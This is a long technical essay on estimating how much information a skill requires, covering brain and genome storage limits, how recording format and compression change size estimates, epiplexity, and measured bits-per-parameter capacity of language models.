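Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate directly how much information an adult brain stores, in order to judge what hardware could run a human-level AI. In his 2023 post *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he argued that it stores at most about 10 GB.

His argument starts from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020. At 32 bits per parameter it takes 700 GB, and Byrnes guessed that compression could reduce this to 100 GB with little loss of performance. He also guessed that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much information about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, entomology and so on as any person does. A person would then hold about 1 GB of it. Byrnes thinks at least a tenth or so of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly stores information of this kind. If the rest stores information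 at the same density, the whole cortex stores about 10 GB.

The factor of 100 is the weakest step, and Byrnes says he is open to arguments that it is far off. One commenter objected that the comparison is circular because it assumes that a 2022 language model already holds everything needed for human-level language. The extrapolation to the rest of the cortex is also uncertain, since vision and movement might take more storage than language. Byrnes replies that engineers have already built decent models for speech recognition, image analysis and robot control, and he believes all of them would compress to less than 1 GB.

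As a check, Byrnes calculated that 10 GB corresponds to permanently storing 100 bits per second for 25 years. Twenty-five years is 7.9 × 10^8 seconds, nights included, which gives 7.9 × 10^10 bits. He thought this rate was probably too high, and it is 50 times Landauer's. The check supports 10 GB as a generous limit but gives little indication of how much smaller the true amount might be.

Spread over 10^14 synapses, 10 GB is only about 0.001 bits per synapse, thousands of times less than the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues measured. Byrnes offers several reasons why the brain might need so many synapses to store so little:

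- The visual cortex contains hundreds of thousands of small units that each process a tiny part of the visual field. Each probably has to learn to detect edges separately, while an artificial network can reuse one set of parameters across the whole image. However, the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex.
- Synapses perform calculations as well as storing information. If one stored bit has to take part in 1,000 calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses.
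- Some synapses may be innate parts of the learning machinery, though Byrnes thinks this accounts for less than a factor of two.

In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit from 10 GB to about 100 GB. A commenter had reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that their text would compress to about 3 GB, still below his original limit. But Peek also memorized phone books, which are harder to compress, and he might have stored images of the pages instead of just the words. Byrnes no longer felt confident in 10 GB and preferred the weaker claim.

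The new figure of 100 GB allows a wider safety margin; no one has measured that much in Peek or anyone else. Storing 100 GB in 25 years would require about 1,000 bits per second, while people take in text at 30 to 60 bits per second. Both limits cover everything a person knows, so a single skill should need only part of the total.

### Compact storage and computation

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, criticized a draft of the post. According to Byrnes's summary, which he warns may be oversimplified, Cannell's main objection was that compact storage requires extra computation. A machine might fit a person's knowledge into a few gigabytes, but using it in that form could take far more computation than the brain needs.

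Byrnes answered by comparing how much computation GPT-3 and the brain do. If GPT-3 stores knowledge compactly and the brain doesn't, the brain should need less computation for a similar amount of thinking. Byrnes estimated that running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once takes about 3 × 10^11 arithmetic operations. He assumed that the cortex performs the equivalent of 10^14 operations per second, that a tenth of the cortex does work like GPT-3's, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. On these assumptions, a thought takes 3 × 10^12 operations, ten times as many as GPT-3 uses.

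This answer is not very strong, because its inputs are too uncertain. A commenter recalculated the comparison with 10^13 operations per second for the brain and 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3. With those numbers, the brain needs less than half as many operations as GPT-3. It is also unclear whether one pass through a language model corresponds to one human thought. Byrnes kept his conclusion but slightly lowered his confidence in it.

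Cannell also doubted that a language model could hold 100 times as much linguistic information as a person, because people are more capable. Byrnes replied that people's main advantage is that they can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, which he attributed mostly to how they learn and only partly to what they have stored.

If Cannell is right about computation, a model that has to run quickly may need a file much larger than the information in it.

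### What the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 3.2 billion according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each base pair is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to store, so 3 billion take 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 MB. The information a person inherits for building a brain must be less than this, because the same DNA also specifies the rest of the body, and much of it may do nothing. The figure is also conditional on having a living cell to read the DNA, which is useless without one.

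*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) compares this limit with the size of different nervous systems. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 90,000 possible connections. Its genome holds about 2 × 10^8 bits, more than enough to list them all. The human cortex has about 10^10 neurons, and listing their connections would take at least 10^15 bits, over 100,000 times what the human genome can hold.

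The genome must therefore specify rules for wiring the brain. A rule can be much shorter than the network it produces. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) gives the example of place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular location. Young rats form a map of locations the first time they explore an open space, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the content of each map depends on where the rat has been.

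The 750 MB limit applies only to the innate part of a skill, so the whole skill could take more. A surgeon's knowledge of anatomy comes from books, teachers and patients, and the genome places no direct limit on how much of it the brain can store. An AI model that starts without the innate part has to get whatever it needs from that part through its design or training.

### Could evolution have supplied pretrained parameters?

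AI models train on far more text than any person reads or hears. Some people call this comparison unfair, arguing that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training for humans. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) replies that the genome is too small to store pretrained parameters, since the largest models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more probably found good hyperparameters (settings such as a network's size and how fast it learns) and loss functions (the measures of error that learning tries to reduce). In his view, people do the equivalent of training parameters within their lifetimes.

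Patel gives the genome's size as 3 GB, which is consistent with one byte per base pair. At 2 bits per base pair it is only 0.75 GB, which helps his argument. But he compares the information in a genome with the size of a model file, and a file can be much larger than the information needed to generate it. So the genome could still supply pretrained parameters if a short set of rules could generate them.

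Evolution seems to supply more than general settings for learning. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents, so their genomes must carry specific information about burrows. Experiments are needed to find out how far such inherited rules can replace a list of parameters.

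### Generating a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues, working in Zador's laboratory, tested this with two artificial networks. The large one performs a task, and the small one represents the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, such as a string of ten 0s and 1s. The small network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every connected pair produces all the weights of the large network.

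The researchers train the large network briefly on its task, then train the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They replace the large network's weights with the small one's approximations and repeat the cycle, 500 times for handwritten digits. Finally, they test the large network using the generated weights, without further training.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct with generated weights | Correct after ordinary training |
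|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score fell to 10%, so the small network had reproduced the arrangement of the weights as well as their general range. A network with 3.3 million parameters, compressed about 3,500-fold, played the video game BeamRider almost as well as a trained network. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, the main result used only 4.9-fold compression, and performance declined modestly at higher compression.

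These ratios count parameters instead of bits. For the digit task, 1,973 parameters replaced 636,010. At 32 bits each, this reduced storage from 2.5 MB to 7.9 KB. If the large network worked equally well with 4-bit parameters while the small one needed all 32 bits, the reduction would be only about 40-fold. The ratios also depend on how oversized the large network was. Shuvaev and colleagues note that researchers can often delete 90% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, which alone is a tenfold reduction.

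Even the BeamRider result is well short of the 100,000-fold compression that the human cortex would require. Larger networks may allow higher ratios, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one bit to each label but quadruples the number of possible connections. However, a small network would still have to generate useful weights from these short labels.

Rules learned for one task sometimes helped with another. A network generated from the rules for CIFAR-10 learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that started with a full copy of the CIFAR-10 weights. But rules learned from handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing, so they seem to have been specific to digits.

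*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) applied the idea to memory tasks. In one, a network sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and must report whether the last n digits contain an odd or even number of 1s, for every n up to 40. The network is a chain of identical modules, with one more added for each step up in n. With 80 neurons per module, each link in the chain has 6,400 weights. A small network with three layers of 16 neurons generated all the links, and its size stayed nearly constant as the chain grew.

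This task suits the method unusually well, because the answer for each n follows from the answer for n − 1 by the same rule. Many facts an expert knows have no such pattern. A few rules might generate the connections for detecting edges in an image, but no short rule will generate the names and doses of a thousand drugs, so a model that can't look them up has to store them.

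## How data format and compression change the estimate

The limits from synapses and genes apply to every skill. To estimate the size of one skill, people often calculate how many bytes it would take to record what an expert read, heard, saw or did while learning it. They treat the total as the size of the skill, or at least as a limit on it, but the total can depend far more on the recording format than on the skill.

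### One player in six formats

The shortest useful record of a chess player's 10,000 hours of study is a log of moves. Assuming the player makes or studies one move a minute, the log contains 600,000 moves. At 12 bits per move, it takes up 0.9 MB.

A record of words takes more space. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel supposes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 20 million words over 10,000 hours. At six characters per word, including the space, and one byte per character, the text takes up 120 MB. Good compression might reduce this to 15 MB, at roughly 1 bit per character for English, though a transcript full of chess notation could compress differently.

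The blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* counts sound as 20,000 pressure readings per second at 8 bits each, or 160 kilobits per second. A faithful recording needs at least twice as many readings, 40,000 per second, to capture the highest pitch a young person can hear. For video, the assumed rate is 5 megabits per second, which is typical of compressed high-definition streaming. Without compression, the same video would take about 1.5 gigabits per second (1920 × 1080 pixels at 24 bits each, 30 times a second).

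| Format | Rate | Total for 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Log of moves | 12 bits a minute | 0.9 MB |
| Text, compressed | 2,000 words an hour, 1 bit per character | 15 MB |
| Text, raw | 2,000 words an hour, 8 bits per character | 120 MB |
| Audio | 160 kilobits per second | 720 GB |
| Video, compressed | 5 megabits per second | 22.5 TB |
| Video, uncompressed | 1.5 gigabits per second | 6,700 TB |

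The player knows the same amount of chess in every row, but the compressed video is 1.5 million times as large as the compressed text and 25 million times as large as the log of moves.

### Lossless compression as prediction

Lossless compression makes a file smaller while letting the receiver restore it exactly. It gives likely symbols short codes, as in Shannon's four-letter code, but here a predictor estimates each symbol's probability from the symbols before it.

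One method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The encoder divides the interval among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities, keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, and repeats this inside that part. If the predictor gave the first three symbols probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the remaining interval is 1/16 wide and takes about 4 bits to identify. In general, a symbol with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The size of the compressed file therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains.

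Language models are trained to reduce their loss, which corresponds to the compressed size of the data. You can therefore calculate how small a model could make a dataset from its average loss on that data. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) points out that this doesn't require building the encoder.

The receiver needs the same predictor to unpack the file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) reports impressive compression by language models, even on data other than text, but does not count the size of the models. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at 16 bits each, so using it to shrink 120 MB of text to 15 MB only helps someone who already has the model. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that the model's size becomes negligible when it compresses enough data, but one person's reading is far too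 little for that. The 15 MB in the table is therefore conditional on having the predictor and excludes the information about English stored in it.

Even a perfect predictor can't compress random detail. Suppose electrical noise in the camera randomly changes the last bit of every colour value in the uncompressed video. There are about 187 million such values per second, so a lossless file would contain 840 TB of noise after 10,000 hours. Learning that noise is useless because the noise in one frame doesn't help to predict the next frame or a good move.

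### Lossy compression and what may be lost

Lossy compression permanently discards some detail. The 5-megabit video is already about 300 times smaller than the uncompressed version, mainly because the format drops detail that viewers are unlikely to notice. An estimate of a skill's size should instead leave out the details the expert could lose without scoring lower on the test.

These two standards can give opposite results. Removing one pawn from a video of a chess game changes only a few pixels but may change the best move. Switching on a lamp in the same video changes nearly every pixel but not the best move, so averaging errors over pixels gives the lamp the larger error. Similarly, a compressed X-ray can look almost identical to the original but lack the faint line that reveals a fracture.

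The information a data format needs to keep also depends on the task. A log of moves keeps everything needed to choose a chess move, but a log of cards and bets might not be enough for poker, where players watch each other's faces.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out that much of the information in training data only determines details of the model that don't affect its performance. Training on a different sample of similar text would produce different parameters but a model that is about as good. Storing the exact training data or parameters therefore preserves many accidental details that no performance test would detect.

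Unpredictable detail can also get in the way of learning. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, argues that a model trained to predict every pixel of a video produces a blurry average because it cannot predict so much detail. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, his alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract description of the scene and leaves out the rest.

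### Epiplexity

An estimate would ideally count the learnable structure in a recording and leave out the noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this structure as "epiplexity", the structural information that an observer with limited computation can extract from data.

The limit on computation is needed because the shortest description of a skill may be too slow to use. A short program can play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could finish the search. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from the rules alone, plays at a superhuman level in a reasonable time, but its network has tens of millions of parameters, while the rules fit into a few hundred bytes. A learner may have to store far more than it received because working everything out again for each move would take too long, so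 the size of a recording is not a strict upper limit on the size of the skill.

To define epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues consider every program that can predict the data within a time limit T. They choose the program that minimizes

**length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions**

The first term is then the epiplexity, and the second is the "time-bounded entropy", the part that still looks random. A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a very short one that gives heads and tails equal chances. A simple repeating pattern also has almost none, because a short program predicts it perfectly. Text has a good deal of both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy.

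How information divides between entropy and epiplexity depends on the observer. The output of a secure pseudorandom number generator has a short description, but Finzi and colleagues prove that it has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer who lacks the seed and is limited to realistic computing time.

#### How to measure it

No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of different sizes and look for the one that gives the shortest total length. They estimate how much information a network contains in two ways.

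The simpler estimate, based on prequential coding, is the model's share of a message like the one Alice sent to Bob in batches. Researchers can calculate it from the loss curve. Suppose a network trains on a million tokens (words or parts of words). The loss averages 6 bits per token over the first 100,000 tokens, 4 bits over the next 400,000 and 3 bits over the last 500,000, so the whole message takes 3.7 million bits. Encoding the same data with the finished network would take 3 million bits. The difference, 700,000 bits or about 88 KB, is the estimate for the network.

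This subtraction is only a heuristic, since it doesn't produce a message from which Bob could rebuild the network without also receiving the data. The other method, requential coding, does produce such a message. The sender and Bob have identical copies of a student network, and the sender also has a teacher network, which usually trains on real data. At each step the student generates a numbered series of candidate texts, and the sender uses the teacher's probabilities to choose one and transmits only its number. Bob regenerates the same text and trains his copy of the student on it.

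Choosing a text takes few bits when the teacher and student networks assign it similar probabilities. If the teacher assigns a text eight times the probability that the student does, the choice takes roughly 3 bits, however long the text is. Finding a suitable candidate can take an enormous number of attempts, so researchers usually calculate the message's length without producing the message.

The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one, but the two correlate well across the datasets that Finzi and colleagues tested. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long as the loss-curve method. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally gives an estimate that takes little compute from a single batch of data. Requential coding can also overstate how much information the finished student holds because, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge,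 it keeps counting information that the student learned early and later forgot.

#### What the measurements show

Some of the clearest results come from artificial data. Finzi and colleagues used rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The next state of a cell depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Networks saw a row and had to predict how it would look 48 steps later. There are 256 possible rules, so any rule can be named in 8 bits, but the results differed greatly:

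- Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted the rows almost perfectly, and there was little information of either kind.
- Under rule 30, they made no progress, so all the information looked random.
- Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and extracted a lot of structure.

In a related experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the intermediate rows before the final one. With enough computation, these networks suddenly gave a shorter total description than those that predicted the final row directly, and the measured epiplexity dropped. They had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, while the others had to learn many shortcuts. A limit on computation can therefore change how much a model must store to perform a skill.

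Finzi and colleagues compared about 5 billion tokens each of web text, online chess games and small greyscale pictures. The text had the most epiplexity and the pictures had the least, although the pictures contained the most total information. Over 99% of the information in the pictures was random, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Qiu and colleagues later used an improved version of requential coding and also found more epiplexity in text than in images. Random strings and simple repeating strings had far less than either.

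The order in which a file presents the same facts also affects the estimate. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final position, which a model can work out by following the moves. The second gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the players might have reached it. With enough computation, the second format led to higher epiplexity. After further training, models from both formats solved chess puzzles equally well, but those trained with the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Both formats contain the same games, so no one could have predicted this difference from the number of bytes on disk.

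#### From a trillion tokens to one expert

Finzi and colleagues also estimate epiplexity for much larger datasets using scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's loss falls as its parameters and training data increase. With unlimited computation, their estimate for a dataset of D tokens approaches

**β / (1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)**

where β and D₀ are constants that describe how quickly the loss falls with more data. For language, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 × 10^9. A trillion tokens then give about 9 × 10^10 bits after conversion from natural logarithms, or 11 GB. The part that remains unpredictable is about 330 GB. The same formula gives about 0.6 GB for a trillion tokens of 32 × 32 pictures and 0.9 GB for a trillion tokens of video.

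The chess player's 20 million words are about 27 million tokens, for which the formula gives 6 MB. This is a rough figure, because researchers fitted the scaling law to much larger datasets and loss-curve estimates tend to be several times too high. The 6 MB also includes ordinary English, which the player knew before learning chess. Still, it is closer to the 9 MB that Landauer's retention rate gives for 10,000 hours than to any of the audio or video totals.

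Epiplexity counts all the structure a learner extracts, whether or not it helps with the task, so it still doesn't measure skill. For example, a network trained on video of chess games might learn a lot about shadows and the players' sleeves. Epiplexity also grows with the size of the dataset, because more data lets a learner detect finer patterns.

A conditional version is closer to what an estimator needs. It gives the program one kind of data as input, without counting its size, and counts only the structure needed to predict another kind. For a radiologist, the input would be the scans and the predicted data would be the correct diagnoses. The program then doesn't have to model the grain of the film unless that helps with a diagnosis. The result still depends on the chosen dataset, so it may leave out rare diseases that appear in the expert criterion.

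### Whether to count the senses

The choice of format causes the most disagreement when people compare children with language models. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Frank (2023) puts the gap between children and models at four or five orders of magnitude. One of several possible explanations he lists is that children connect language with what they see and hear.

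Some people argue that the gap disappears if one counts everything the senses deliver. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through vision, roughly as much as all the text on the internet. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records a version of the argument that reaches about 10^15 bytes by multiplying 16,000 waking hours by 2 million optic nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes per second each. At 1 byte per second per fibre, the total would match LeCun's estimate.

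*On the efficiency of human intelligence* compares a three-year-old child with Llama 65B, an older language model trained on 22.4 trillion bits of text. A child who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 47 million waking seconds by age three, and would match that total by taking in 474 kilobits per second. The post estimates that vision alone provides 26 gigabits per second, based on 576 million pixels per eye and 23 bits per pixel.

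Another post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, estimates a total of about 159,000 TB by age 30 and calls this a high upper bound. Totals this large measure what the eye might detect rather than what reaches the brain. The optic nerves carry an estimated 1 to 10 megabits per second. At 10 megabits per second for 16 hours a day, 30 years of vision comes to about 800 TB, about 1/200 of the post's total.

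Critics object that most of this input is repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) calls the raw rate meaningless, giving the example of someone sitting in a room staring at a computer screen. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* replies that internet text is repetitive too, and that repetition helps a learner work out what matters. Both points are fair, but video is more repetitive than text. Compression shrinks the chess player's text about 8-fold, while video can be shrunk about 300-fold before most viewers would object to the loss of quality. Repetition may help a learner without adding much that the learner has to store.

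The other reply is based on people born blind or deaf. Patel argues that they may lack abilities tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra sensory data can't be what makes people smart. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar argument, but describes deaf and blind people as much worse at language tasks while often having normal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

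Raw bandwidth is a poor guide to what a person learns, even if some sensory experience is essential. Losing vision would reduce a child's total sensory input about 6,000-fold, but general intelligence falls by far less. This evidence does not show that people can learn from as little data as a transcript contains, however. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* puts touch at about 4 megabits per second, so by its count a blind child still takes in well over 474 kilobits per second.

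Patel also claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no figures, and the claim is doubtful for people who grow up among fluent signers, since sign languages are full languages.

Whether an estimate must include visual data depends on the skill. Blind people play competitive chess by touching the pieces and hearing the moves, so an estimate for chess can leave out vision, but one for reading X-rays can't. In both cases, the expert takes in much more information than they keep. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, a person would retain less than a millionth of the data in a 5-megabit-per-second video.

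### How to choose a format

An estimator who starts from a recording can avoid most of these problems by working through the following steps:

1. Write down what the system receives in the test and what it must produce. In chess, it might receive a position and have to choose a move. In radiology, it might receive a scan and a medical history and have to give a diagnosis.
2. Choose the smallest format that keeps everything that could change the right answer. To check the choice, give experts only the reduced record and see whether their scores fall. Chess players can work from a printed diagram, but radiologists may miss fractures in heavily compressed scans.
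3. Leave out the bytes needed to record the test inputs, since the system will receive those anyway. The estimate should cover only the information needed to get from the input to the right output.
4. State which predictor the receiver already has. A figure based on 1 bit per character assumes a good model of English, so it should not stand for a system that starts with nothing.
5. Remove the unpredictable detail. If someone has trained a network on the data, its loss curve gives a rough measure of the structure it extracted. Otherwise, compare the total with what a person could retain in the same number of hours.
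6. Repeat the estimate in another format that passes the check in step 2. If the answer changes by orders of magnitude while the experts' scores stay the same, the estimate still includes details of the recording that the skill does not need.

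## How many parameters and bytes hold a given amount of information

The formula for file size requires c, the number of bits held per parameter, and b, the storage precision. To measure c, researchers train a network on more information than it can hold and calculate how much it has kept. They make up the data themselves so that they know exactly how much information it contains.

### Facts about invented people

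In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated short biographies of made-up people. Each person has a name, chosen from 160 million possible names, and six attributes chosen at random from fixed lists.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
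| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The names carry information too, because a model has to learn which of the 160 million possible names belong to people in the data. With a million people, this takes log₂ 160, or about 7.3 bits per name. That brings the whole dataset to about 55 million bits, or 7 MB.

Allen-Zhu and Li measure how much a model has learned from the probabilities it gives to the right answers. Before training, a model can do no better than give each of the 200 birth cities a probability of 1/200, which leaves 7.64 bits of uncertainty. If the trained model gives the right city a probability of 1/4, only 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the model has learned 5.64 bits. The total over all people and attributes, divided by the number of parameters, is c. Stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance" don't count, because they are the same for everyone.

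The measurement depends on choosing the facts at random because a designer could build any fixed set of facts into the program that runs a network, and the network would then need no parameters to reproduce them. Facts chosen at random after the program is finished can't be built in this way, so the information must be in the parameters.

The models used the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models held up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. The peak stayed near 2 when Allen-Zhu and Li changed the network's depth and width, or the number of attributes or possible values. Models also learned nearly everything in datasets that contained up to 1.8 bits per parameter. A designer storing B bits of such facts can therefore plan for B / 1.8 parameters.

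A model might recite a biography without being able to use the facts in it. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models could answer nearly all the questions whose answers they had memorized, though models filled to their limit got about a sixth fewer right. They could do this because each biography had appeared in many different wordings. When each biography appeared in a single wording, models stored almost as many bits but could use almost none of them to answer questions.

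### What lowers the figure

The rate of 2 bits per parameter requires each fact to be repeated often in training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit. A web-scale dataset might repeat the capital of the United States a million times, but an unusual drug interaction could easily appear fewer than 100 times.

The network's design matters much less. With 1,000 exposures, GPT-2 and two newer designs, LLaMA and Mistral, all stored about 2 bits per parameter. Even removing the layers that many researchers regard as the main store of facts made little difference. With 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as the newer designs, and removing those layers reduced the amount stored by a factor of more than 1.5.

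Some large models use a "mixture of experts", in which each layer contains many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 blocks per layer, which used about 9% of their parameters per token. Ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much information per parameter as these models did, counting all parameters. An estimator should therefore apply c to every parameter in the file, including those that a given token doesn't use.

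Irrelevant training data can do far more damage. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much text about other people, most of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the useful knowledge stored by the model fell 20-fold, to about 0.05 bits per parameter. With 1,000 exposures, it rose to about 0.8. Highly repetitive filler did not reduce it. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage cut the 20-fold loss to a 2-fold one, probably because the model could learn which passages to memorize.

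These results favour a specialist model over a general one. A model trained repeatedly on carefully chosen medical text could store close to 2 bits per parameter, while one trained on the same facts mixed into a large collection of web pages might store far fewer of them.

### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) try to separate what a model has memorized from the general patterns it has learned. A model that completes "What is 2^100?" correctly may have memorized the answer or learned to multiply. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that captures the general patterns in the data. If the reference model needs 500 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 200, the trained model holds about 300 bits of information specific to that passage.

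The capacity test used training data with no general patterns to learn. Each training example was a string of 64 tokens, each chosen independently and with equal probability from 2,048 possibilities. A token therefore holds 11 bits of information and a string holds 704. Since knowing one string doesn't help to predict another, a model that can encode a training string in fewer than 704 bits must be relying on its memory of that string.

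The researchers trained models of up to about 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. Each model memorized small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size, the amount it stored stopped increasing. One model with 6.86 million parameters held 25.1 million bits, or 3.1 MB. Models trained at 16-bit precision held an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, ranging from 2.9 to 3.9. A separate fit to the results gave 3.64, and people usually quote 3.6.

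A caption in the paper lists the capacity of a model with 6.86 million parameters as 23.9 MB, but the unit should be megabits. In megabytes, the capacity would be 28 bits per parameter. That is impossible because c can't exceed b, and a 16-bit number can't hold 28 bits.

### Why the figures differ

Morris and colleagues count everything a model memorizes about a string. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, although the model must also store English sentence patterns and connect each name with facts that appear in different wordings and orders. Some parameters presumably hold these patterns and connections, which Allen-Zhu and Li don't count.

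The amount of training also differs. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step. The model with 6.86 million parameters could store about 36,000 strings, and training on a set of that size would have repeated each string about 57,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped at 1,000 exposures. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the gap.

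Other measurements give different values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but had small models memorize random labels, and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a lower bound of 2.00 bits per parameter in an update to an existing model.

| What the model memorizes | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
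| Random strings, 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |
| Random strings, 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Random labels | 0.78 |
| Biographies, 100 exposures, seven-eighths irrelevant text | 0.05 |

For facts that a model must recall in answer to varied questions, a c of 2 bits per parameter is the better choice, or 1 if the facts are rare in the training data. A c of 3.6 suits exact strings such as serial numbers and is an optimistic estimate for other material. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but this range doesn't account for any of the conditions that lower c.

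Values between 1 and 2 have a long history. Friedland, Metere and Krell (2018), in *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks*, review the theory of the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. A perceptron with k parameters can produce this many different labellings of n points, provided that the points don't line up in some special way:

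**T(n, k) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, k−1)]**

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A perceptron with 3 parameters can produce all 8 labellings of 3 points, so it can store any 3 bits, or 1 bit per parameter. With 6 points, it can produce 32 of the 64 labellings. The share is always half at 2k points, and when k is large it drops steeply beyond that, so other theorists put the capacity at 2 bits per parameter. The agreement with Allen-Zhu and Li may be a coincidence, since language models are far more complicated. But the perceptron stores only a bit or two per weight even though its weights can have unlimited digits, so more digits need not mean more capacity.

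### Whether the rate is constant

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that models store a fixed number of bits per parameter. They trained one-layer models on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the narrowest model that got every fact right, where width is the number of values a model uses to represent each token. They tuned the training separately for each case and allowed up to 40,000 exposures.

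The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, N, as N rose from 45 to 49,920. A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so the count grew as (log N)². If this held for a complete model, a small network could store a very large number of facts.

However, this count leaves out the embedding table, which has a row of parameters for every name and relation in the facts. In these experiments, the table gets longer as the number of facts increases. N random facts with n possible answers contain N × log₂ n bits. For large N, that is far more than (log N)² parameters can hold at any ordinary precision, so most of the information must be in the table. If the number of rows grows in proportion to N and the width grows with log N, the table's parameters increase about as fast as the information. The results are then compatible with a roughly constant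 c for the whole file.

Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that about √N parameters are enough to memorize N yes/no labels. Ten billion labels contain 10 billion bits. If 100,000 parameters hold them all, each must hold about 100,000 bits, so the file is no smaller than the labels themselves.

Basareh and colleagues argue more convincingly that earlier studies trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. If so, 2 bits per parameter may be too low for models trained longer. But they found diminishing returns from adding layers at a fixed width and training budget.

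### From facts to skill

All these measurements concern memorized items, and none of them tests the assumption that parameters hold judgment as densely as facts.

The assumption could fail in either direction. Skill has structure that random facts lack, and networks can exploit it. When Basareh and colleagues included facts that implied one another, such as relations that hold in both directions, the models could memorize more facts. Facts that follow from others add no information, so this affects I. Anyone who has already reduced I for this reason should not raise c as well.

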